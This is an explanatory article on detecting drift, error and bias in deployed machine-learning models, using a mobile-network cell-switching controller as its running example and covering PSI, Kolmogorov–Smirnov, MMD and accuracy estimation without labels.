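# Drift, misclassification and conflicting predictions as signs of error and bias in deployed AI

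## What is being watched, and what can go wrong?

A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters are learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Once an organisation deploys a model, or starts using it on live cases, its answers can get worse as the world changes, even if nobody has changed the code. Some answers may also have been wrong from the start, in a kind of case that nobody thought to test. Model monitoring is the practice of measuring a deployed system to catch both problems. Operators look mainly for inputs that no longer resemble the training data, errors concentrated in one kind of case, and different answers to nearly identical inputs.

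Testing before release is no substitute for monitoring a deployed system. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that such tests mostly run in controlled settings that cannot account for the dynamics of real use. They also found that validated monitoring methods, and even a common terminology, are still at an early stage. It therefore helps to define the terms with a single example.

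### A controller at a mobile-phone mast

A typical mast serves three directions, or sectors, and in each sector several radio frequencies cover the same ground. A cell is one frequency in one sector. Operators need the overlap at midday but little of it at three in the morning, so they keep some cells on at all times for coverage and let others, the capacity cells, sleep when traffic is low. In the usual rule-based version, described in *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues, 2026), a capacity cell goes to sleep when the share of its radio resources in use drops below one threshold and wakes when the load on its associated coverage cell rises above another. *BeGREEN Intelligent Plane for AI-driven Energy Efficient O-RAN management* (2026) describes this kind of switching as one of the main energy-saving uses proposed by the O-RAN Alliance, an industry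 body for open radio networks.

A learned controller replaces the fixed thresholds with a forecast. Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues (2026) built one in *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints*, using a month of a European operator's records from 70 5G cells at 24 urban sites, in fifteen-minute steps. The model takes in the load on a 5G cell and its neighbouring 4G cells over the last two and a half hours, and the data speed the operator wants to guarantee. It then estimates the probability that the 5G cell must stay on for the next fifteen minutes. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, the cell switches off and its users move to 4G.

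Such a controller can make two mistakes. An "outage decision" switches the cell off when it should have stayed on, and users get worse service. A "missed opportunity" leaves it on for no benefit and wastes electricity. With the threshold at 0.5, the model was right in 91.3% of cases on average. The test ran on stored records and switched no real cells, so the right answers came from what the researchers call an oracle, a program that simulates moving the recorded 5G traffic onto the 4G cells and estimates whether the promised speed would have held.

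The model is a policy, a learned rule that maps a system's observations to its actions. It is designed to work inside a control loop, which *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes as a cycle of observing the network's state, analysing it, deciding on an action and applying it, with feedback into the next round. The feedback matters for monitoring because the action changes what the model observes next. For example, a sleeping cell reports zero load however many people are nearby.

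As a hypothetical example for this real controller, suppose a stadium opens next to one of these masts some months after training. On match evenings the load climbs from almost nothing to the maximum within half an hour, a pattern that did not occur in the weeks used for training. An engineer who compares current loads with a reference window, the stretch of past data used as a baseline, will find that the two no longer match.

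Outage decisions then start to cluster on match days. The error rate over a whole year hardly changes, because matches take up only a small fraction of the year's quarter-hours. But within the slice "match evenings at this mast", the controller may be wrong most of the time. A slice is any definable subset of cases, such as those from one location, from one sensor or in one kind of situation.

The operator also has a second mast on the far side of the ground, with the same equipment and almost the same load. The model outputs 0.21 for one mast and 0.19 for the other. With the threshold at 0.2, one cell stays on and the other is switched off. Reiss and colleagues had to set the threshold at roughly this value to guarantee 10 megabits per second and keep outage decisions under 5%. The two outputs are conflicting predictions, meaning different outputs for inputs that ought to receive the same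 output. The model receives only the loads and the promised speed, so a tiny difference in load must have changed the decision.

None of these signs proves that the model has failed. Loads can change while the decisions remain correct, a bad month of matches can be due to chance, and any threshold will separate some nearly identical cases.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs (the recent loads) and Y for the right answer (on or off). P(X) describes how often each pattern of load occurs, P(Y) how often each answer is right, and P(Y|X) how likely each answer is to be right given a particular pattern. The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

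P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stands still.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, if the bars around the stadium keep the evenings busy all week, heavy loads that were rare in training become common, but a heavily loaded cell still needs to stay on. Whether the controller performs worse depends on how well it learned that region of feature space, the space of measured inputs in which each case is a point.

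In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. In August the city empties and the cell could sleep far more often, but quiet and busy hours each look the same as before. The model still goes wrong because its estimates are based on the old proportions of quiet and busy hours. For example, a medium load might occur in 20% of the quarter-hours that need the cell and in 10% of those that do not. If half of all quarter-hours need the cell, there is a two-in-three chance that the cell must stay on at that load. If only a fifth of them do, Bayes' rule gives (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), which is one in three. Label shift therefore also changes P(Y|X) wherever the input is ambiguous, so the three kinds overlap more than their definitions suggest.

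Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the right answer for a given input. For example, on a Saturday the mast carries two and a half hours of light traffic before the stadium gates open. Before the stadium was built, that pattern meant the next quarter-hour would be idle too. Now forty thousand phones may follow it, so the right answer for the same input has flipped.

Concept drift of this sort often happens because something the model does not measure has changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, explains that such drift is hard to detect because the change happens in a hidden variable. If the engineers had fed the fixture list to the controller, the first match would have been a covariate shift, a new value of a known input. Research on cell switching contains a real example of the same choice about whether to make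 a variable an input. In *Policy-Guided ML for Energy Savings*, Reiss, Camps-Mur and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a guaranteed speed of 15 megabits per second, with the speed fixed in the training answers. If the operator raises the guaranteed speed, the right answer changes for the same loads and the model needs retraining. The later controller takes the guaranteed speed as an input, so raising it within the range the controller learned is only a change in X.

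Papers use different terms for drift. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) uses "real" drift for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual" drift for a change in P(X) alone. Leest and colleagues add prediction drift, a change in how often the model gives each answer, which an operator can measure without knowing the right answers. They also separate natural drift, which comes from the world, from unnatural drift, which comes from a broken data pipeline. Some causes fall between these two. *RANPilot* (2026) reports measurements in which operators' own reconfigurations of the radio network shifted the traffic data so much that an anomaly detector with a fixed model raised extensive false alarms over normal traffic.

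We know only partly how common these problems are in live networks. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) tracked forecasting models over several years of daily records from a major US carrier. The error in forecasts of traffic volume jumped in April 2020, when the COVID-19 lockdown began, and fell back later that year. Boosted trees, random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and recurrent neural networks all showed the same pattern, so the problem was unlikely to lie in any one type of model.

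### What "bias" means

Every forecast has some random error. If the controller is too cautious at one mast tonight and too bold at another tomorrow, with no pattern, the mistakes tend to cancel when an engineer averages them. Statistical bias is error that leans the same way in a definable kind of case, and more averaging will not remove it. To test a load forecast for bias, an engineer can take the mean of (predicted − actual) within a slice of cases. As cases accumulate, this mean approaches zero if the error is only random, but not if the forecast is biased. Liu and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from suburban base stations, which shows where the model is least accurate but not whether it predicts too high or too low. They also found that the model overestimated in some phases and underestimated in others, and that the overestimates coincided with periods when people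 moved around less.

A model can be deliberately biased toward one kind of error. Operators usually mind outages more than wasted energy, so the researchers set the threshold low and accept more missed opportunities to save energy. In the study with the fixed speed, a balanced model reached 92.6% of the oracle's energy savings and made outage decisions in 9.1% of the cases where the cell should have stayed on. Holding outages to 3% cut the savings to about 82% of the oracle's. The bias that warrants an alarm at the mast is therefore a departure from the balance the operator chose, such as an outage rate of 40% on match evenings against a limit of 5%.

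Bias can also mean unfair treatment of groups of people. If wrong switch-offs fell mainly on a district where many households have no fixed broadband and rely on their phones, the operator would have a fairness problem, whatever the average error. Errors that are mostly in one direction aren't necessarily unfair to a particular group. Those behind match-day outages, for example, affect whoever bought a ticket. A model whose errors don't favour either direction can still treat a group badly if its errors are larger for that group. Leest and colleagues describe fairness monitoring as a separate strand that tracks disparities between subgroups over time.

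Learned-policy bias is a tendency that a policy learned from its training data or reward and that persists from case to case. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), a European telecoms standard, warns that a model trained on unevenly distributed data may learn the unevenness instead of the true pattern. Logs from live networks are uneven because, as Bouton and colleagues point out, operators rarely try varied actions on customers. The logs therefore contain few examples of unusual choices, and a model trained on them can become insensitive to the effects of its actions. A reward can also bias a policy. If a controller learns by trial and error, and its reward gives full credit for saved energy but too small a penalty for slow service, it will switch cells off too readily everywhere.

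An engineer can change the deliberate lean in a second by moving a threshold, but this learned tendency is spread through the model's parameters and usually takes retraining to remove. It also differs from drift because it was present from the first day. Comparing today's loads with the training data will not expose it, because it came from that data.

### Late answers and silent failures

To count errors, an operator has to know the right answers. Label delay is the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. At the mast, this delay depends on the type of mistake. The operator can detect an outage decision within minutes from slow speeds on the 4G cells. A missed opportunity may never be detected, because nobody measures how the 4G cells would have performed with the 5G cell off. The operator can only simulate that, as the oracle does. An error count based only on live measurements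 will therefore tend to miss the wasteful mistakes.

Other predictions can't be checked for months. The forecasts that Liu and colleagues studied looked 180 days ahead, because operators need at least that long to plan and build new capacity. A model whose training data ended on 1 July 2018 made its first forecast for 28 December, and nobody could have scored that forecast until then, even if it was badly wrong.

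Operations teams ordinarily check whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error message. The stadium controller would pass all these checks even on the worst match evening of the season. The server would respond in time, the output would be a valid number between 0 and 1, the base station would accept the command and the cell would go to sleep as instructed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, calls such cases silent failures. They arise because the system's behaviour depends on learned parameters and incoming data as well as on code, so a check on the code covers only part of it.

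### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring adds a second, slower loop around the first. The operator logs the model's inputs and outputs, what the network then did, and the right answers as they arrive. The monitor compares the inputs with a reference window and the errors with an agreed limit, and raises an alarm if the gap is large enough. Setting that threshold takes judgement, because a sensitive monitor has a high false alarm rate (it goes off when nothing relevant has changed) and an insensitive one has a long detection delay (the time between a real change and the alarm).

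The test results for the cell-switching models show how hard the comparison can be. Reiss and colleagues chose settings that kept outage decisions within 10% and 5% in one week, and the following week the rates were 10.5% and 5.1%. They take this as a reason to retrain regularly, because network behaviour varies from week to week. That may be right, but the overshoot could also come from how they chose the settings, and one week of data is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. For each limit, they picked the least cautious setting that met it, and a setting chosen that way will often exceed the limit slightly in later weeks even if nothing has changed.

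After an alarm, someone has to diagnose the cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website whose logs suddenly show fewer visits from younger users. Several causes could produce similar statistics, and each needs a different response. If a marketing campaign is attracting older shoppers, the change is harmless and the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has actually changed users' behaviour, the model needs retraining. If the data format has silently changed, the pipeline needs repair.

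Under the ETSI standard, the operator compares the model's outputs with actual network measurements and, if performance is poor, deactivates, retrains or replaces the model. For controllers that learn by trial and error, the standard also calls for fall-back actions, such as returning to a method without such learning. At the mast, that could mean going back to the old sleep and wake-up thresholds. A trigger is a rule that turns a monitoring signal into such an action. According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a central controller in O-RAN networks supervises the deployed applications and determines when they need retraining, based on falling accuracy or a changed environment.

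Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools largely automate observation, detection and alerts, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production.

An operator who relies on this cycle needs to know which kinds of error each signal can and cannot reveal. Comparing loads will not flag the Saturday before the match, because the loads are ordinary until the gates open. The operator can count errors by slice only once the right answers are known, and only for slices that somebody thought to define. If both masts at the stadium switch off at kick-off, their predictions do not conflict, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

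## How is drift in the inputs measured?

To measure drift, an engineer compares recent inputs with those in the reference window. Every method needs a formula that turns the difference into a number. Two samples differ a little even when they come from the same source, so every method also needs a threshold above which chance is an unlikely explanation. The usual methods don't need the right answers, so an engineer can apply them as soon as the inputs arrive. For the same reason, they can detect a change in P(X) but not a change in P(Y|X) alone.

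### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current customers resemble those in the data behind a credit-scoring model. The engineer splits the range of a feature into B bins and finds the share of cases in each bin, q_j for the reference window and p_j for the recent data. The index adds up one term per bin:

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) · ln(p_j / q_j)

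The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. Suppose that light, medium and heavy loads made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the quarter-hours at a mast in the reference window, and now make up 40%, 30% and 30%. The light bin contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.8) = 0.022 and the heavy bin contributes (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(1.5) = 0.041. The medium bin contributes nothing because its share is unchanged. The PSI is the sum, 0.063.

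*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual PSI thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. Other users set the threshold for a significant change at 0.2, as does *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI. None of these thresholds depends on the number of cases, although chance differences are much larger in small samples.

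Statisticians know how large those chance differences should be. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out the rule. With n recent cases, m reference cases and no drift, the quantity nm/(n+m) × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so the expected PSI is

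(B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, 50 new cases and a very large reference, a feature that has not changed has an average PSI of 9/50, or 0.18. This is just below the alarm threshold of 0.2, and by the chi-square rule the PSI will exceed that threshold about 35% of the time. Potgieter and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with a higher threshold of 0.25. With ten equally likely bins and no shift, the PSI exceeded the threshold in 23.6% of runs with 50 cases and 0.9% of runs with 100.

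In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often this happens in daily monitoring, using Adult Income, a public census dataset with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. The PSI used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. In the table, the predictions from the chi-square rule assume 14 independent features with equally full bins, and count any day on which at least one feature exceeds the threshold.

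| Cases per day | Average PSI with no drift | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Predicted alarm days out of 30 | Alarm days in Singh's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0 | 1.6 |

The rule explains the alarms at 50 cases but far too few of those at 100 and 150. Rare bins may account for the rest. Most people in the census data have no capital gains, for example, so the bins for that feature cannot be equally full. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the samples. The software then has to replace the zero with another value. A bin that holds 2% of the reference data will be empty in about 13% of batches of 100, and if the software replaces the zero with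 0.0001, the bin adds about 0.1 to the PSI. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because it stays finite when a bin is empty.

A better threshold accounts for the size of both samples. PDtoolkit's *Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a function for the statistics language R, calculates such thresholds from the chi-square rule. If an engineer compares two weeks with equal amounts of data but treats the older week's distribution as exact, the threshold will be half what it should be. Ba calculates that with five bins this mistake raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

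In very large samples, a threshold that depends only on chance will flag changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore ask the operator to first state the largest tolerable change, such as five percentage points in any bin, and raise an alarm only when the data show a larger one. Their simulations also show that a fixed threshold can give inconsistent results at different sample sizes. When the true PSI was 0.1, a moderate shift, the measured value reached 0.25 in 55% of runs with 50 cases but in only 0.03% of runs with 500.

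### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of one feature without any bins. For every value x, the engineer finds the share of cases at or below x, F_ref(x) in the reference window and F_new(x) in the recent data. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

For example, if the load was below 40% in 70% of past quarter-hours but in only 45% of recent ones, D is at least 0.25. For continuous data and reasonably large samples, chance alone produces a D above 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) about 5% of the time. With a large reference sample, this threshold falls from 0.19 for 50 new cases to 0.06 for 500. The test suits categories less well. Potgieter and colleagues note that with discrete data the correct threshold depends on the reference distribution.

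Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose the loads on a 5G cell and its 4G neighbour used to rise together, but after a reconfiguration one rises when the other falls. Each load could keep the same distribution, so D would stay near zero for both, even though the model now receives combinations that were rare in its training data.

### Comparing many features at once

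Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead of single features. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases. The common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart in feature space. The squared MMD combines three averages:

MMD² = (mean similarity between pairs of recent cases) + (mean similarity between pairs of reference cases) − 2 × (mean similarity between a recent case and a reference case)

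If both samples come from the same source, a recent case is on average as similar to a reference case as to another recent one, and the terms roughly cancel. By contrast, averages of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50 give a result of 0.22. The width σ determines how close two cases must be to count as similar. A common rule, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) follows, sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs of cases.

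To decide whether 0.22 is large, the engineer can run a permutation test. A program pools the two samples, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD, repeating this a few hundred times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as high as the real one, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Comparing two samples of 5,000 cases with MMD requires tens of millions of similarity scores, and a simple permutation test repeats the calculation for every split. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, reduce the computation by dividing the data into small batches, measuring the distances between pairs of batches and testing the average. In their simulations, this method detected more shifts than the full calculation did in the same computing time. In one test case, they introduced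 a correlation of 0.07 between every pair of 100 features, a change that testing each feature separately can miss. MMD detected this change more often with larger batches. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) instead approximates the kernel with 500 random features. On synthetic data with 768 dimensions, the approximate and exact versions led to the same decision in all three scenarios tested.

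A classifier can also compare whole cases. The engineer labels the reference cases "old" and the recent ones "new", trains a classifier to tell them apart on half of each sample, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guessing, and with equal numbers of old and new cases it will be right about 50% of the time. Out of 100 test cases, 59 correct answers are significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 test cases, 51% accuracy is enough, so accuracy is a better guide to the size of the shift than significance is.

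This method lets the engineer look at the cases that the classifier most confidently labels "new" and see what has changed. But the classifier will also use any feature it receives, including a timestamp or a counter that only goes up. Oda (2026) warns in *What Changed?* that such features separate any two periods of a stream, even a perfectly stable one, and must be left out.

### Embeddings and model outputs

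A single pixel or word carries little information, so testing raw images or text one feature at a time is rarely useful. Engineers often compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an input, and similar inputs usually have similar embeddings. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality tools, describes two common methods: measuring the distance between the average embeddings of the two samples, and calculating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Comparing averages takes little computation, but the average may not change if half the embeddings move in one direction and half in the opposite direction. With either method, an engineer who replaces the embedding network must also recompute the reference embeddings, because the new network will compute different embeddings for the same inputs.

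Embeddings can also help detect drift in network measurements. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a system that runs both KS and PSI on the raw data and on features a neural network has learned from them. The paper treats a PSI below 0.1 as no significant difference and argues that PSI can work well even with little data. With a fixed threshold, the claim about little data cannot be right in general, because PSI with ten bins and 50 cases averages 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

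The model's output is an even shorter summary of the input. The model at the mast outputs a single probability, so an engineer can use one KS test to compare this week's outputs with those from the reference window. But the summary discards information. If stadium traffic replaces an equal amount of office traffic near the mast, the model might produce the same mix of probabilities from quite different inputs.

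### Which method detects the most?

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), presented at NeurIPS in 2019, was the first broad comparison of how well these methods work for images. It used two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with the test images altered in ten ways. The changes included added noise, rotation, attacks designed to fool the classifier and the removal of some images of one class. The researchers varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, and drew samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

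The researchers compared several ways of summarizing the images in each sample, then tested for a shift at the 5% level. When a summary had several numbers, they ran either a KS test on each number or a single MMD test on all of them. The best method ran KS tests on the ten class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. With 100 images, it detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 43% for the best version of MMD, 36% for KS tests on raw pixels, and 21% for a classifier trained to separate old from new images. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% for the class probabilities, 72% for raw pixels, and 67% for the old-versus-new classifier. The researchers did not run MMD on more than 1,000 images because it required too much computation.

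These averages combine very easy shifts with very hard ones, so they depend on which shifts the researchers chose. With 10,000 images, the best method always detected strong noise but detected faint noise in only 10% of tests. When the researchers removed images of one class, the method detected the change in 7% of tests with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. The methods also detected that the sixes in MNIST's official training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its test set, a difference nobody had introduced. This difference did not harm the classifier's accuracy, so detecting a shift does not by itself show that accuracy will suffer.

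Recent comparisons don't all favour the same methods. Singh also tested how well methods detect drift, by gradually raising the ages in the census data over ten days. With 200 cases a day and a final shift of 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days and PSI on 84%. A classifier trained to tell old data from new raised an alarm on 46%, and MMD never did. With a final shift of five years, KS fell to 30% and PSI to 40%, and the classifier detected nothing.

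MMD's failure here does not make it a poor measure in general. Singh changed only one of the 14 features, which favours tests that examine each feature separately. MMD measures distance across all the features together, so the 13 unchanged ones can make a large shift in age look small. Singh also used the default kernel settings and acknowledges that MMD needs more careful tuning. Rabanser and colleagues altered whole images and found that MMD and separate tests performed about equally well.

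Oda's comparison used artificial data streams in which either the inputs or the correct answers changed halfway through. A classifier that compared old inputs with new ones raised no false alarms and detected the shift in inputs after 1,000 cases. Like any method that uses only the inputs, it missed every change that affected only the correct answers.

The choice of method therefore depends on what change the engineer expects. A good starting point is KS tests for tables of numbers and the model's outputs for images. MMD or a classifier is more useful when combinations of features matter. Any of these methods will miss a small shift if the sample is too small.

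### How false alarms multiply

Most monitors check many features every day. If an operator tests 50 features at the 5% level and nothing has drifted, the average number of false alarms is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 a day, or 75 in a month. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 = 92%

Related features, such as the loads on neighbouring cells, tend to raise false alarms on the same days. This leaves more days with no false alarms, but the average remains 2.5 a day.

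The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 50 features is then flagged only if its p-value is below 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm that day is at most 5%. However, the stricter threshold may miss real but modest shifts.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The engineer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with (k/50) × 0.05, which gives thresholds of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. The procedure flags every feature up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0027 and 0.01, and the rest are well above their thresholds, it flags three features, whereas Bonferroni flags two. When the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flagged features will be false alarms.

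Singh's published results do not support the paper's conclusion that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms and makes the detectors less sensitive. For KS, MMD and a third statistical test, the false alarms are identical with and without the correction at every batch size from 50 to 500. The table of detection rates has no corrected results, so it cannot show a loss of sensitivity. The paper also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as 0.007, when 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

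The uncorrected KS results are surprisingly low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 15 days out of 30, but the average was never more than 0.4. The software may have already applied a correction in both versions. MMD runs only one test a day on all the features together, so it needs no correction for multiple tests across features. Singh's PSI results aren't affected by such corrections either, because PSI used a fixed threshold.

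These corrections apply to the tests on one day, but a monitor repeats the tests every day. Even an overall false alarm rate of 5% a day would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Oda replaces the repeated tests with a betting test, which starts with an imaginary stake and, as each case arrives, bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever grows to 20 times its original size is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. In Oda's experiments, this version raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect a real change.

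### Choosing the reference window

All of these measures depend on which data the engineer chooses as the baseline. Comparing new inputs with a fixed window, such as the training data, shows how far they have moved since training. Comparing them with a sliding window, such as the previous week, shows only recent change and can miss slow drift completely.

Suppose the load at a mast grows each week by 2% of its standard deviation. If the loads follow a bell curve, the KS distance between one week and the next is about 0.008. Each week contains 672 quarter-hours, and the 5% threshold for two samples of that size is 0.074, so a monitor that compares neighbouring weeks will hardly ever detect the growth. If the monitor compares each week with the first week instead, the distance passes the threshold after about ten weeks and reaches 0.40 after a year.

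A fixed reference window can instead mistake seasonal changes for drift. If the reference covers May and June, the quiet weeks of August will look like drift every year, even if the training data included several summers. On a shorter scale, 50 consecutive quarter-hours cover only about half a day, so their loads will differ from a full week's even if the network hasn't changed.

An engineer can compare matching periods, such as this August with last August or Saturday evenings with earlier Saturday evenings, but this leaves fewer cases. Four Saturdays from 6 to 8 p.m. provide only 32 quarter-hours. If the reference window is just as small, the expected PSI with ten bins and no drift is 9 × (1/32 + 1/32), or 0.56.

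Consecutive readings also resemble each other, but the thresholds for PSI, KS and MMD assume independent cases. A day with 96 similar readings contains less information than 96 random ones, so chance differences between days are larger than the formulas predict. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem to future work. One practical solution is to calculate the measure for many past weeks when nothing was wrong and set the threshold just above the usual values.

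The data from past weeks used to set a drift threshold must be as varied as the live data. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that a KS monitor raised 5.4 times as many false alarms when real traffic was more varied than the data used to set its threshold.

The engineer also has to decide when to replace the reference. Oda's monitor adopts the new data as its reference after each alarm, which stops it from reporting the same change repeatedly. But if nobody has adjusted the model, the monitor raises no further alarm about the change even though the model is still receiving unfamiliar inputs. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes a system for predicting quality in sintering, an industrial process that fuses powdered ore into lumps. The system replaces its reference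 only after the model has been retrained on recent data, so it always compares new data with the conditions to which the model has adapted.

Replacing the reference can also cause a problem when old conditions return. Oda tested a stream of data with a controlled temperature cycle and found that in three of its six periods, the right answers depended on the inputs in almost the same way. A monitor that keeps only the latest period as its reference can raise an alarm each time the cycle returns to conditions that the model has already learned.

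## When does drift mean the model is getting worse?

A drift alarm does not tell the operator whether the model now makes more mistakes. If e(x) is the probability that the model is wrong on input x, its overall error rate is

error rate = Σ P(x) · e(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Measures such as PSI, KS and MMD compare the old and new P(x) and take no account of e(x). The error rate can therefore rise while P(x) stays the same, and P(x) can change a great deal without affecting the error rate.

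### Why inputs alone are not enough

Suppose a simplified controller distinguishes only light and heavy loads, and the stadium's opening changes the right answer for a light load.

| Load | Share of quarter-hours, before and after | Model's answer | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | Off | Off | On |
| Heavy | 50% | On | On | On |

The model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but the distribution of loads does not change. The distributions of the model's answers and confidence do not change either, because the model computes both from the loads. Any statistic that a monitor calculates from these numbers will have the same distribution as if the stadium had never opened, so collecting more data will not help the monitor detect the drop in accuracy.

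*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves the general result that any rule for detecting a change in the labelling from the inputs alone will be wrong half the time if a change is as likely as no change and the inputs have the same distribution either way. The proof does not rule out detecting the change with outside information, such as the stadium's fixture list.

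Experiments confirm that a monitor without access to the right answers can completely miss a change in them. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested such a label-free monitor on TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, by swapping the class labels in the test data and leaving the inputs alone. On nine of ten datasets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the monitor separated changed batches from unchanged ones no better than before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a similar test of a monitor for risk decisions, in which none of the monitor's indirect measures changed at all when only the right answers changed.

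These changes were artificial, and real concept drift often affects the inputs too, as on match evenings at the stadium. An input monitor may then raise an alarm, but it is responding to the change in load, and the size of that change is a poor guide to how many decisions are now wrong.

A large change can also do no harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give an example with two classes whose centres are four standard deviations apart. The share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, which any of the usual drift tests would soon detect. But a boundary halfway between the two centres misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so the overall error rate stays at 2.3%.

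### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels, an operator can estimate the new error rate only by assuming something about what has changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, nobody can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless the assumptions determine P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, in the new data. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

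**Reweighting** assumes that the engineer knows which kind of shift has occurred. Under covariate shift, the error rate for each input is the same as before, so the engineer can take old labelled cases and give each one the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_ref(x)

The weighted error rate then estimates the error rate on the new data. Under label shift, each example's weight is instead the share of its correct answer in the new data divided by that answer's share in the old data.

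The choice between the two can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a simple controller keeps the cell on whenever the load is heavy. In the labelled data, half the quarter-hours need the cell, and the load is heavy in 90% of those and 30% of the others. The controller is wrong in 25% of quarter-hours with a heavy load, 12.5% of those with a light load and 20% overall. In August the share of quarter-hours with a heavy load falls from 60% to 42%.

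If this is covariate shift, the new error rate is 0.42 × 25% + 0.58 × 12.5%, or about 18%. If it is label shift, the share of quarter-hours that need the cell must have fallen to 20%, since 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The controller wrongly switches the cell off in 10% of those and wrongly leaves it on in 30% of the rest, so its error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%, or 26%. The same load data are therefore consistent with either a slight improvement or a clear deterioration. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right in both situations.

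Reweighting also fails when the labelled data has nothing like the new inputs, for example when no past quarter-hour resembles a match evening. If only two or three do, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the model happened to be right on them.

A broken data pipeline can produce the same shift as a real change in the population. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) treat the two causes separately. Their method reproduces the observed changes in old data with known labels and measures the model's performance on it. For example, if a sensor has started to return zeros, an engineer can put zeros into the old data. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

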